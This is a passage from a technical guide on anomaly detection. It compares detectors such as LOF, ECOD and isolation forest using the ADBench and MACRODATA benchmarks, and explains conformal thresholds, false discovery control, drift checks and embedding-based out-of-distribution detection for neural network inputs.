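| Diffusion (DTE) | They look like ordinary records with noise added | k or network design | Neighbour search or one network pass | Nearest records in the version without a network |
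| Pretrained detectors | They stand out from the reference data as in the artificial tables | None to tune; limits on rows and features | One or more passes that use the reference records | None directly |

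## Choosing a detector without labelled anomalies

An operator needs labelled anomalies to compute the AUROC of several detectors on the same data and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose two detectors each flag 100 of 10,000 unlabelled inputs and agree on 20 of them. Investigating all 180 flagged inputs would show which flags were false alarms, but not how many anomalies are among the 9,820 inputs that neither detector flagged.

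Without labelled anomalies, operators mostly rely on benchmarks, which run many detectors on public data sets with known labels. How useful the results are depends on how closely those data sets resemble the operator's own data.

### From ten data sets to 57

Goldstein and Uchida compared 19 detectors on ten data sets, which they chose so that each anomaly is a single record. LOF did much better than HBOS on some data sets and much worse on others. The gap between them on network traffic was about 0.4, which is enough to move a detector's mean over the ten data sets by about 0.04, so a small lead in the mean is weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

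ADBench is larger, with 30 detectors, 57 data sets and 98,436 experiments. Only 3,010 of the experiments ran an unsupervised detector on unaltered data, and the rest involved labels, artificial anomalies or corrupted data. Han and colleagues fitted each detector to 70% of a data set, anomalies included, and tested it on the other 30%. They used the default settings for all detectors.

The table shows the average published AUROC for each of six of the 14 unsupervised detectors. The third column leaves out 12 datasets with fewer than 1,000 records.

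| Detector | Mean, all 57 data sets | Mean without 12 small tables | Data sets where it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.739 | 0.724 | 6 |
| COPOD | 0.722 | 0.702 | 6 |
| ECOD | 0.720 | 0.706 | 5 |
| HBOS | 0.718 | 0.699 | 5 |
| Distance to k-th nearest neighbour | 0.694 | 0.695 | 8 |
| LOF | 0.621 | 0.627 | 5 |

Thirteen of the 14 detectors came first on at least one data set, and none came first on more than ten. LOF came first on five data sets and last on five others.

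Han and colleagues enlarged the 12 tables with fewer than 1,000 records to 1,000 each by repeating records. Lymphography has 148 records, so each one appears about seven times. An anomaly's nearest neighbours are then likely to be its own copies, which is the masking problem again. This probably explains why the nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.559 on Lymphography while HBOS, ECOD and isolation forest all scored above 0.99. HBOS leads the nearest-neighbour distance by 0.025 over all 57 data sets but by only 0.004 without the 12 small tables. Small tables may differ in other ways too, so the copies may not explain the whole change.

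Han and colleagues conclude that no unsupervised detector is statistically better than the others. The 14 detectors may still differ in quality, and they note that two deep detectors, Deep SVDD and DAGMM, did surprisingly badly. Because the test corrects for comparing 91 pairs of detectors, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0005 to count as significant. That is hard to reach when the ranking changes so much between data sets.

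### Why ECOD came first in its own paper

The result seems to conflict with the ECOD paper, in which ECOD had the highest mean AUROC of 12 detectors. But that paper compared averages over 30 data sets, and ECOD led isolation forest by only 0.016.

The choice of data sets can easily produce a lead of that size. In ADBench, the difference between ECOD and isolation forest has a standard deviation of about 0.08 across data sets, so its mean over 30 data sets has a standard error of about 0.015. The order was reversed on ADBench's collection, where isolation forest led on 32 data sets and ECOD on 25.

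The software implementation also matters. COPOD and ECOD have the same published score formula, but PyOD computes their scores differently. On Pima, a set of diabetes records, COPOD scored 0.691 and ECOD scored 0.515.

### Results by type of anomaly

Han and colleagues also tested the detectors on artificial versions of the 47 older data sets, with one kind of anomaly at a time. LOF was significantly better than all other unsupervised detectors on local anomalies, and the nearest-neighbour distance was significantly better on global ones. It also did best on dependency anomalies, with LOF second. On clustered anomalies the one-class SVM did best and LOF did poorly.

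HBOS, COPOD and ECOD did not lead on any of the four kinds. The way the anomalies were made suggests where they should do well:

- Many values of global anomalies fall in sparse bins or tails, so per-feature detectors should find most of them.
- On dependency anomalies, such as q, per-feature detectors should do little better than chance.
- Local anomalies have five times the variance of ordinary records. If there is one bell-shaped cluster, a two-sided tail score on a single feature has an AUROC of about 0.73, and more features help. With several clusters, the anomalies of one can fall among the ordinary values of another.
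- If clustered anomalies make up 5% of the data and lie beyond every ordinary value of a feature, each has a tail share of at most 5% and still scores higher on that feature than any ordinary record. LOF may miss them because they are dense among themselves.

These are expectations from the design, and an operator should confirm them on data like their own.

Corrupting the data hurt the unsupervised detectors most. When each anomaly appeared six times, their median AUROC fell by 16.4%, while detectors that used labels barely changed. In a dataset with the benchmark's median anomaly share of 5%, this duplication raises the share to 24%, so anomalies are no longer rare. Average precision rose in the same test, but the increase is misleading because the score expected from random guessing also rises with the share of anomalies.

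Adding irrelevant features, up to half of the total, lowered AUROC by up to 10% for unsupervised detectors. No fully supervised detector lost more than 5%, because training on labels helps a model ignore irrelevant features.

### What changed with 2,446 data sets

*MACRODATA* has three parts. For OddBench, Ding and colleagues searched web tables for a column in which one value indicated a problem, such as "fraud" or "failure". They inspected 2,907 candidates by hand and kept 790. OvRBench has 856 classification data sets in which the largest class is treated as normal and a sample of the other classes is treated as anomalies. SynBench has 800 artificial data sets.

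The table shows average ranks among 14 detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. Lower is better.

| Detector | OddBench | OvRBench | SynBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of Gaussian mixtures | 5.83 | 5.57 | 3.40 |
| Average squared distance to k neighbours | 5.91 | 5.94 | 6.47 |
| One-class SVM | 6.42 | 6.97 | 10.77 |
| Distance to k-th nearest neighbour | 6.76 | 6.51 | 6.77 |
| LOF | 6.86 | 6.97 | 4.92 |
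| Isolation forest | 8.43 | 7.99 | 12.02 |

LOF beats isolation forest on all three parts of *MACRODATA*, the biggest change from ADBench. The most likely reason is that *MACRODATA*'s reference data contains only inliers, whereas ADBench's includes a natural share of anomalies. Such contamination hurt LOF the most in Bershtman and Cohen's tests. The benchmarks also differ in their data sets, settings and main measure, so contamination may not be the only cause.

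The larger collection also showed many statistically significant differences, including for the pretrained detector OutFormer, which outperformed every other detector tested on the combined data. With thousands of data sets, however, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

Two of ADBench's findings held up. Deep detectors that need fitting to each table did worse than classical ones, even on OddBench tables with more than 100 features, where the deep detectors had an average rank of 8.74 and the classical ones 7.04. Detectors also did best when their assumptions matched the anomalies. For example, OutFormer had an average rank of 1.34 on artificial outliers from Gaussian mixtures, which resemble part of its training data, but 6.76 on outliers made by changing the causal links between features.

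*MACRODATA* did not test HBOS, COPOD or ECOD, so ADBench is still the broadest comparison that includes them.

### Weaknesses of the benchmarks

Many benchmark anomalies are just members of a smaller class. In ADBench's yeast data set of protein measurements, 34% of the records count as anomalies. All 14 unsupervised detectors had an AUROC below 0.5 on it, which means they usually ranked anomalies as more normal than inliers. Data sets like this are a poor test of whether a detector can find a broken sensor.

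Ding and colleagues argue that ADBench mostly contains global outliers that resemble random noise. Their indirect evidence is that three of the best detectors on it with clean reference data, including the nearest-neighbour distance, in effect look for records that resemble ordinary ones with noise added. They also object that some of its data sets are too easy, some are nearly impossible and some are near-duplicates of others. One pair they list as near-duplicates, BreastW and Mammography, is a mistake because the two have different numbers of features and records.

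OddBench contains anomalies that somebody recorded as anomalies, which is closer to what a monitor has to detect. But it includes a table only if a random forest trained on labelled examples could separate the table's anomalies from its normal rows with an AUROC of at least 0.6. It therefore leaves out tables whose anomalies are hard to distinguish by their features. The filter also favours random forests in a later comparison, where a supervised random forest consistently beat OutFormer.

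How a comparison handles settings can also change a detector's rank. On ADBench with clean reference data, the nearest-neighbour distance had an average rank of 9.0 with a recommended k of 5, but 11.1 when Ding and colleagues averaged its results over several values of k. An operator who cannot tune k should expect a rank closer to 11.1, unless the recommended value suits the data.

Averages can also hide poor results on particular datasets. The nearest-neighbour distance has a respectable mean of 0.694 on ADBench despite scoring 0.034 on the http dataset. LOF has a better combined rank than the nearest-neighbour distance in *MACRODATA* (6.20 against 6.68), but only because of the artificial data. It ranks slightly worse on both collections of real tables.

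The combined Elo ratings in *MACRODATA* are even less reliable. Elo, a system from chess, raises or lowers each detector's rating after every data set. The combined ratings are almost identical to those for SynBench alone. LOF has a combined rating of 1,265 and a SynBench rating of 1,266, and isolation forest has 633 for both. Presumably SynBench's artificial data sets came last and overrode the earlier results.

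### How much a better choice could gain

ADBench's results give a rough upper limit on how much any method of choosing a detector could help. Using isolation forest on every data set gives a mean AUROC of 0.739. Using the labels to pick the best of the 14 detectors for each data set raises it to 0.803. A perfect choice would therefore gain 0.064, and somewhat less in practice, because a detector sometimes scores highest by chance.

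Most operators do not need to consider all 14 detectors. Always picking the better of isolation forest and the nearest-neighbour distance would give 0.770, almost half of the possible gain.

### Internal measures

An internal measure evaluates a detector using only the unlabelled data and the detector's scores. Mass-Volume, for example, rates a detector higher if its low-scoring region holds most of the records in a small volume. IREOS measures how easily a classifier can separate each high-scoring record from the others.

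Internal measures such as IREOS replace the missing labels with an assumption about what outliers look like. IREOS suits isolated outliers, so it may rank a detector that finds isolated but harmless records above one that finds a tight group of fraudulent ones. *Automated Machine Learning for Unsupervised Tabular Tasks* (Singh, Gijsbers and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work found little or no correlation between internal measures and accuracy measured on labels. Internal measures are also slow on large data sets. An operator therefore has little reason to use them to choose a detector instead of using a fixed default.

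### Borrowing the choice from similar data

Another approach is to find a labelled data set that resembles the new one and use a detector that worked well there. MetaOD does this with collaborative filtering, which film services use to predict viewers' ratings. It treats the labelled data sets as viewers and the detectors as films. It then predicts which detectors will do well on the new data set from features that can be computed without labels.

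LOTUS, the method of Singh and colleagues, first searches for the best combination of preprocessing, detector and settings for each labelled data set in a collection. For a new data set, it finds the most similar one in the collection and reuses its combination.

The difficulty is comparing tables with different features, such as blood tests and engine readings. LOTUS first converts each table into statistically independent components. It then uses an approximation of the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances between records within each table:

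GW = min over P of Σ (A(i, i′) − B(j, j′))² P(i, j) P(i′, j′).

Here A(i, i′) is the distance between records i and i′ in the first table, B(j, j′) is the distance between records j and j′ in the second, and P(i, j) is the weight with which record i is matched to record j. The sum is small if pairs that are close in one table match pairs that are close in the other. If a second shoe shop had the same ten boxes but listed the right shoe first, the distances between boxes would be the same in both tables, so GW would be 0.

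Singh and colleagues report that LOTUS did significantly better than the methods they compared it with. Its weakness is that the similarity between tables depends largely on ordinary records, which make up most of any table. Two banks may have nearly identical customers, while one suffers from single huge payments and the other from bursts of small, similar ones. LOTUS could rate their tables as almost identical even though they need different detectors. An operator should check that the anomalies in the matched data set resemble the expected ones.

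### Combining detectors

An operator can also run several detectors and combine their scores after putting them on a common scale. One way to do this is to subtract each detector's mean score on the reference data and divide by the standard deviation. Another is to replace each score with its rank among the same detector's scores on the reference data.

For the ten points, the ranking depends on how the two detectors' scores are combined. With k = 2, LOF gives q a standardised score of 2.28 and each end of the line 0.46. PyOD's ECOD gives q −0.76 and each end 1.69. Averaging the two scores puts q third, at 0.76, behind both ends at 1.08. Taking the higher score for each point puts q first.

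Averaging scores suits detectors that look for the same kind of anomaly, because it evens out their random errors. Taking the maximum suits detectors that look for different kinds, because one high score is enough to flag an input. But the maximum also passes on every detector's false alarms, so one poor detector can make the combined score much worse.

There is limited evidence that averaging different types of detectors improves results. The ensemble of Gaussian mixtures was the best classical detector in *MACRODATA* and one of the least sensitive to its settings, but it combines models of the same type. Neither *MACRODATA* nor ADBench compared a simple average of different types of detectors, such as LOF and ECOD, with the individual detectors.

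### Testing with injected anomalies

Operators can make their own test by adding artificial anomalies to ordinary records that the detector was not fitted on, then computing an AUROC. The best artificial anomalies imitate faults that could really happen. In a table of patient records, these might include a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, a misplaced decimal point, or one patient's blood results attached to another's record. The last is a dependency anomaly, which HBOS and ECOD would tend to miss.

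If nobody knows which faults to expect, the four recipes in ADBench for generating synthetic anomalies are a starting point. However, the recipe for clustered anomalies multiplies the mean by 5, which has no effect on standardised data with a single cluster because the mean is already 0.

An injection test can rule out a detector that misses an important fault. It is less good at identifying the best detector overall, because the result depends largely on which anomalies the operator injects. A test made only of global anomalies would favour the nearest-neighbour distance, whatever kinds of anomaly arrive later. Reporting the results for each fault separately is better than averaging them.

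Knowing what kind of anomaly to expect can help more than having labels. On ADBench's local anomalies, no detector that used labels beat LOF when half or fewer of the anomalies were labelled.

### What a few labels add

Real anomalies are still worth collecting. Han and colleagues gave semi-supervised detectors labels for 1% of the anomalies in the training data and left everything else unlabelled. Most of these detectors outperformed CBLOF, a clustering-based detector that the researchers treat as the best unsupervised method. Most fully supervised detectors needed labels for 10% of the anomalies to do the same.

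| Share of anomalies labelled | Median AUROC, semi-supervised | Median AUROC, fully supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.756 | 0.608 |
| 5% | 0.810 | 0.727 |

With 1% of the training anomalies labelled, the gain over CBLOF's mean AUROC of 0.730 is modest, but 1% is very few labels. A data set with 5,393 records, the median size in ADBench, and 5% anomalies has about 190 anomalies in its training part, so only about two would be labelled. The AUROC figures may be slightly too high because the small tables contain repeated records, so a labelled anomaly in the training data can have copies in the test data.

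Labels helped much more on some data sets than on others. On annthyroid, the classifier CatBoost scored 0.956 with 1% of the anomalies labelled, while the best unsupervised detector scored 0.820. On letter, a data set of letter images, the best of 16 detectors that used labels scored 0.747, while the plain nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.862 without them. In the tests with artificial anomalies, labels helped most with clustered ones, because a few examples show what the rest look like.

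An operator can also use labels to compare unsupervised detectors without training anything, but this takes more labels. With 1,000 inliers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.08 if there are ten labelled anomalies and about 0.04 if there are 50. Ten anomalies are therefore enough to identify a detector that fails completely, but not to distinguish an AUROC of 0.78 from one of 0.82.

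The labelled anomalies should not all come from the flags of one detector. That detector would look better than it is, because the anomalies it missed would never enter the test. Anomalies found through complaints, repairs or random checks give a fairer comparison.

### A procedure for choosing

1. **Describe the expected anomalies.** If an anomaly consists of many records, such as a burst of individually normal requests, the operator should first combine them into one record, for example the number of requests per user per hour. Goldstein and Uchida recommend this kind of conversion because nearly all unsupervised detectors look for single unusual records. For other anomalies, the table suggests where to start.

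| Expected anomaly | Start with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One extreme value | Range checks and the largest per-feature score | Other features can hide it in a summed score |
| Moderately extreme values in many features | ECOD or isolation forest | Correlated features count the same evidence repeatedly |
| A broken relation between features | Nearest-neighbour distance, or LOF with a small k | HBOS and ECOD miss it |
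| Unusual only for its own group | LOF | Anomalies in the reference data |
| Many similar anomalies | A reference set from before they began, or a one-class SVM | LOF treats them as a normal cluster |

2. **Consider how clean the reference data is.** If it probably contains anomalies, isolation forest and the per-feature detectors are safer than LOF or a nearest-neighbour distance with a small k. If people have checked it, the neighbour-based detectors become more attractive.

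3. **Check the size.** HBOS and ECOD can handle millions of records. For neighbour-based detectors, a random sample of 10,000 reference records is a reasonable start, since ADBench cut all larger tables to that size. The sample may leave out rare but legitimate groups, so the operator should add some of their records deliberately.

4. **Decide who needs an explanation.** If a reviewer has to see which value caused an alarm, HBOS and ECOD can show each feature's contribution. A neighbour-based detector can show the most similar reference records instead, which may be more helpful when the problem is a combination of values.

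5. **Test two or three candidates with injected faults.** Any candidate that misses a fault the operator cares about should go, however well it did in a benchmark. If no single detector finds all the important faults, two detectors with separate alarms are easier to interpret than one combined score.

6. **Fall back on a simple default.** If nobody can say what the anomalies will look like, the average distance to the nearest neighbours is a good choice for clean reference data and isolation forest for data of unknown quality. Running both covers more kinds of anomaly, at the price of more false alarms.

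## Setting the alarm threshold

Even if a detector ranks inputs well, an operator still has to decide which scores should trigger an alarm. AUROC doesn't help with this decision because it depends only on how the scores rank inputs. Adding 10 to every LOF score leaves AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 1.5 would then flag every input. The operator therefore needs to know how often a given threshold will flag ordinary inputs by mistake, which is the question that *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) starts from.

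### The contamination setting

In PyOD, ECOD and other detectors set their thresholds through the contamination parameter, the expected share of outliers. This parameter defaults to 0.1 in the base class that all PyOD detectors share, according to PyOD's *API CheatSheet*. With 10,000 reference records, PyOD therefore labels about 1,000 as outliers by default, whether the data contains none or 3,000. scikit-learn used the same default for LOF until version 0.22, when it switched to the threshold it attributes to the LOF paper.

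Even a well-chosen value does not guarantee the false-alarm rate on new inputs, because the threshold comes from the detector's scores on the reference data it was trained on. An autoencoder that has partly memorised its reference data reconstructs that data more accurately than new inliers, so a threshold that flags 1% of the reference data may flag 5% of new inliers.

PyThresh, a toolkit designed to work with PyOD, computes a threshold from the outlier scores, so the user doesn't have to guess the share of outliers. An operator with a limit on false alarms still has to measure how many that threshold produces.

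PyOD can also convert scores into "probabilities", but its simplest method only rescales them linearly to the range 0 to 1. On the ten points, with LOF at k = 2, the ordinary pair (1, 1) gets an outlier probability of about 0.5. The record with the highest score gets 1, even in data without outliers.

### Thresholds from held-out inputs

A better procedure measures the false-alarm rate on ordinary inputs that the detector has not seen:

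1. Split the ordinary reference data at random into two parts.
2. Fit the detector on the first part.
3. Score the second part, the held-out inputs.
4. Set the threshold at a high quantile of these scores, such as the score that only 1% of them exceed.

The conformal p-value makes this exact for small samples. For a new input and m held-out inputs, it is

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (m + 1).

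A small p-value means that few ordinary inputs score as high. Because of the added 1, p is never 0, even if the new score is higher than all the others.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that a system that flags every input with p ≤ 0.01 will flag an ordinary input with a probability of at most 1%. This guarantee holds if new ordinary inputs and held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. If no scores are tied, a new ordinary score is then equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. The guarantee applies to any detector, although a poor one will miss most outliers.

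Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but successive readings from one sensor usually are not, because each resembles the last. X-rays taken in January may also not be exchangeable with those taken in July.

The detector must also score every input by the same fixed rule. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that PyOD's ECOD and COPOD break this condition and so lose the guarantee. ECOD breaks it because it pools new inputs with the reference data, which an operator can avoid by storing the sorted reference values.

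### How many held-out inputs are enough

With m = 999, p ≤ 0.01 means that at most nine held-out scores equal or exceed the new one, so the new score must be higher than the tenth-highest held-out score.

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over many possible samples of 999. An operator has only one sample, and its tenth-highest score may be too low or too high by chance. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the rate actually achieved, which in this case is Beta(10, 990), with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points. For nine samples in ten, the rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.6%.

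An operator who needs more certainty that the false-alarm rate will stay below 1% can use a higher threshold. Using the sixth-highest score instead of the tenth keeps the rate below 1% for about 93% of samples. This lowers the average rate to 0.6%, but the system will also catch fewer outliers. Holding out more inputs also makes the rate more predictable. With 9,999 inputs, its standard deviation falls to 0.1 percentage points.

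A false-alarm rate of 0.01% requires about 10,000 held-out inputs, because the smallest possible p-value with m held-out inputs is 1/(m + 1). With 999, no input can have a p-value below 0.1%, so a rule that flags p-values of 0.01% or less never flags anything. With 9,999, the threshold is the single highest held-out score, which varies a lot between samples. In about one sample in seven, the actual false-alarm rate is more than double the target. Matching the relative error of the 1% example would take about 100,000 held-out inputs.

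Operators with little data can divide it into ten parts and score each part with a detector fitted on the other nine. Every record then has a held-out score, which lowers the smallest possible p-value, but the exact guarantee no longer applies.

### Outliers among the held-out inputs

Outliers in the held-out set usually push the threshold too high, so the alarm flags fewer inputs than intended. If five of the 999 held-out inputs are outliers with very high scores, the tenth-highest score overall is the fifth-highest among the ordinary inputs, and the false-alarm rate drops to about 0.5%. In Bashari and colleagues' image tests, with a target rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate was 0.8% when outliers made up 1% of the reference data and 0.4% when they made up 5%.

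*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) lists three exceptions in which the false-alarm rate can exceed its target: the held-out outliers were planted by an adversary, have low scores, or also contaminated the detector's training data. The excess is small, so missed outliers are the larger danger. In the worst case under Bashari and colleagues' formula, every outlier scores below the threshold, and 50 such outliers among the 999 held-out inputs raise the rate from 1% to at most 1.05%.

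### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are truly unusual. The detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the normal inputs.

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 100 | 80 |
| Ordinary inputs | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 80 of the 10,079 flags are right, or fewer than 1 in 100. In general, if π is the share of outliers, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

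πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

In this example, more than 99% of the inputs with p-values of 0.01 or less are ordinary, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that an input has a 1% chance of being ordinary.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the thing being looked for is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the rarity of network attacks makes the false-alarm rate the limiting factor for systems that look for them. With the numbers above, raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% would increase the share of correct flags only from 0.8% to 1.0%. To make half of the flags correct at a detection rate of 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.008%.

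### Controlling the share of false flags

An operator can also set a target for the share of flags that are wrong. The average of this share is the false discovery rate. The standard method for controlling it, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, works on a batch of N inputs:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/N, where α is the target.
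3. Flag the k inputs with the lowest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

Suppose a batch of ten inputs has p-values of 0.001, 0.045, 0.055, 0.09 and six above 0.3, and α is 20%. The limits for the first four are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. The third is the last p-value below its limit, so the procedure flags the first three inputs, including the second, even though its p-value is above its limit.

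The limits come from estimating the number of false alarms. If the system flags every input with a p-value up to t, it should raise at most about Nt false alarms. If it flags k inputs in total, the share that are false alarms is at most about Nt/k, which is at most α when t is at most kα/N.

All the p-values depend on the same held-out inputs, so they are not independent. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works, because the dependence is positive: an unusually low set of held-out scores lowers all the p-values together. They tested a variant that also estimates the share of inliers, using isolation forest as the detector, on batches with 10% outliers and a target of 20%.

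| Data set | Mean share of false flags | Exceeded for one calibration set in ten | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 22.8% | 98.1% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 22.8% | 67.9% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 28.6% | 17.6% |
| ALOI | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0% |

The mean stayed close to or below the target in every case, but the detection rate ranged from 98% to 0%. Controlling false flags cannot make up for a detector that ranks the outliers badly. Bates and colleagues also offer stricter p-values that protect operators with an unlucky held-out set. These barely changed the detection rate on shuttle but cut it from 17.6% to 5.9% on mammography.

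Even with a good held-out set, the target share of false flags is an average over many batches. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that most existing methods control only this average, so the share can be much higher on a particular day, and every flag is wrong on a day without outliers.

Rare outliers also require a very large held-out set. Flagging 100 of the million daily inputs with a target of 20% requires p-values of at most 100 × 0.2/1,000,000, or 0.00002, which takes at least 49,999 held-out inputs. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) likewise notes that the size of the held-out set becomes a much tighter limit when outliers are rare. The detector must also catch 80 of the 100 outliers while flagging only about 20 ordinary inputs.

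The procedure needs the whole batch before it can flag anything. There are versions for inputs that arrive one at a time, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that these are more conservative in practice, because they cannot use later p-values.

### Separate thresholds for groups

An overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups. If 95% of a hospital's X-rays show adults and 5% show children, false-alarm rates of 0.5% for adults and 10.5% for children give an overall rate of 1%.

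The remedy is to compare each new input only with held-out inputs from its own group. Each group then has its own threshold and its own 1% rate. Each group needs at least 99 held-out inputs for a 1% rate to be possible, and 999 to achieve it within about 0.3 percentage points. When the context varies continuously, as with age or time of day, there may be no natural groups. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) develops p-values for detecting inputs that are unusual given their context.

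Separate thresholds make sense only for groups that the monitored model can handle. If the hospital trained its model only on adults, a separate threshold for children would suppress useful warnings.

### When the traffic changes

Suppose the scores of ordinary inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the threshold is 2.33, which flags 1% of them. If the scanner producing the inputs wears out and all scores rise by 0.1 a month, the threshold flags 3.4% of ordinary inputs after five months and 9.2% after ten. At a million ordinary inputs a day, daily false alarms rise from about 10,000 to more than 90,000. Scores can also drift downwards, which is harder to notice because the only sign is fewer alarms.

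The simplest check is to track the share of inputs flagged. With 10,000 ordinary inputs a day and a 1% rate, about 100 flags are normal, give or take 10. But a threshold based on 999 held-out inputs can easily flag 1.3% of ordinary inputs, or 130 a day, without any drift. The share flagged in the first few weeks is therefore a better baseline than the nominal 1%.

A conformal martingale, which Hennhöfer and colleagues include in their software, accumulates evidence of change over time. One version starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5/√p for each new input with p-value p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, while a p-value of 1 halves it. If nothing has changed and the p-values are uniform and independent, the average factor is 1, and an alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off over the entire stream. P-values computed from a single fixed held-out set are not independent,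 so this bound is only approximate.

The value shrinks over a long run of ordinary inputs. After 1,000 of them it is typically around 10⁻⁸⁴, so if the inputs later change, the value would take a long time to get back up to 100. The software therefore offers a version that keeps restarting.

If only the mix of inputs has changed, an operator can reweight the held-out inputs instead of collecting new ones. The weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish held-out inputs from recent ones, and held-out inputs that look more like recent ones get larger weights. For example, if 50 of 1,000 held-out X-rays show children but half of recent X-rays do, each held-out child's X-ray gets a weight of 10 and each adult's gets a weight of about 0.53.

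Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) explain in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* that the correction makes the held-out set less informative. They measure the loss by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w are the weights. In the hospital example, it falls from 1,000 to about 190. The smallest possible p-value for a new child's X-ray rises from 0.1% to 10/1,010, or 0.99%, so the system could only just apply a 1% threshold. Weighting also cannot help with kinds of input missing from the held-out set.

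### What automatic refitting can hide

Some operators deal with drift by resetting the threshold every night to the 99th percentile of that day's scores. The system flags about 1% of inputs every day, whatever arrives. This repeats the problem of the contamination setting, and it also means that operators can't use the alarm rate to detect trouble. If a fault starts to affect 3% of inputs, the nightly reset still leaves only 1% above the threshold, so at least two thirds of the faulty inputs fall below it. If the operator also refits the detector on that day's inputs, the faulty inputs become part of the reference data.

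Before each refit, the operator can apply the old detector and threshold to the new data and record what share of inputs they flag. A jump from 1% to 4% is a reason to investigate before replacing either. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) describes a more formal check that uses the p-values of a whole data set to test how contaminated it is.

If the operator leaves out every flagged input before resetting the threshold, the threshold falls with each reset and the system flags more ordinary inputs. Suppose the traffic is entirely ordinary and the first threshold flags 1% of it. The next threshold is the 99th percentile of the remaining 99% of scores, so it flags 1.99% of all inputs. After ten such resets, the system flags about 10.5%, although the traffic hasn't changed. The operator should remove only confirmed outliers, as when cleaning the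 reference data.

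## Applying the detectors to inputs of neural networks

LOF, HBOS and ECOD need a table with fixed columns, but many neural networks take images or text. An operator can build such a table by running each input through a network and recording the numbers that one of its layers produces. This vector, called the input's embedding, becomes one row of the table, with one column per number. The embeddings of past inputs serve as the reference data.

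### From pixels and words to table rows

An image could be one row of a table, with a column for each pixel value, but a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size, would have 150,528 features. A larger problem is that the distance between two images' pixel values is a poor measure of how similar their contents are. If a strip of six pixels alternates between black (0) and white (1), moving the pattern by one pixel changes every value, so the distance between the two strips is √6, or about 2.45, the largest possible. A grey strip with every value at 0.5 is only 1.22 from either. A detector that used these distances would treat plain grey as more similar to the stripes than the same stripes moved by one pixel.

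Text has no natural columns, because messages differ in length. Counting words gives one column per word in the vocabulary, but "refund my ticket" and "give me my money back" share only the word "my". A good text embedding puts the two messages close together.

A table of embeddings still has hundreds or thousands of columns. The widely used image networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 produce 512 and 2,048 numbers at their next-to-last layer. The text model BERT produces 768, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produces 3,072.

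### What an embedding leaves out

Most methods use the output of the next-to-last layer, because the last layer only turns that output into class scores. Training shapes the next-to-last layer to separate the classes, so its output keeps information that helps with that task and may discard other information.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, reaching 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. In the next-to-last layer, the dogs overlapped almost completely with the cats, and a distance score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. If two inputs have the same embedding, every detector gives them the same score.

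Earlier layers of a network may keep more information about an input than the final features do. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) measured detection at several depths of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Earlier layers often worked better than the final features, for example on TinyImageNet photographs. Lee et al. therefore combined the scores from all layers, with weights from a classifier trained on validation samples. Training this classifier directly requires examples of unusual inputs, but Lee et al. report that the method can be tuned with the training data alone.

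Another option is to take the embedding from a separate network trained on a much wider range of images. Such a network can probably distinguish dogs from cats. But the outlier scores then depend on that network's features, which may not capture a difference that worsens the monitored model's predictions, such as the noise pattern of a new scanner.

### Distance to the nearest class

Lee and colleagues score an input by the Mahalanobis distance from its embedding to the nearest class mean. They compute the mean embedding of each class in the training data, and one shared covariance matrix from each embedding's deviation from its own class mean. An input between two classes could look ordinary if the distance were measured from a single overall mean. The method needs the training labels, which the owner of a classifier normally has.

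One test of the Mahalanobis distance used a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as the unfamiliar inputs. At a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images, the network's confidence score detected 32% of the house numbers, the Mahalanobis distance detected 55%, and the full method detected 96%. The full method also combines scores from the network's layers and nudges each image towards its nearest class before scoring it. Together, these two additions improved detection more than the change from confidence to distance did.

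### Distance to the k-th neighbour

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the embeddings of each class follow a normal distribution, with the same covariance for every class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming et al., 2022) tested the embeddings of each class and found that they were not normally distributed. It proposed using the distance to the k-th nearest training embedding instead, which does not assume a particular distribution.

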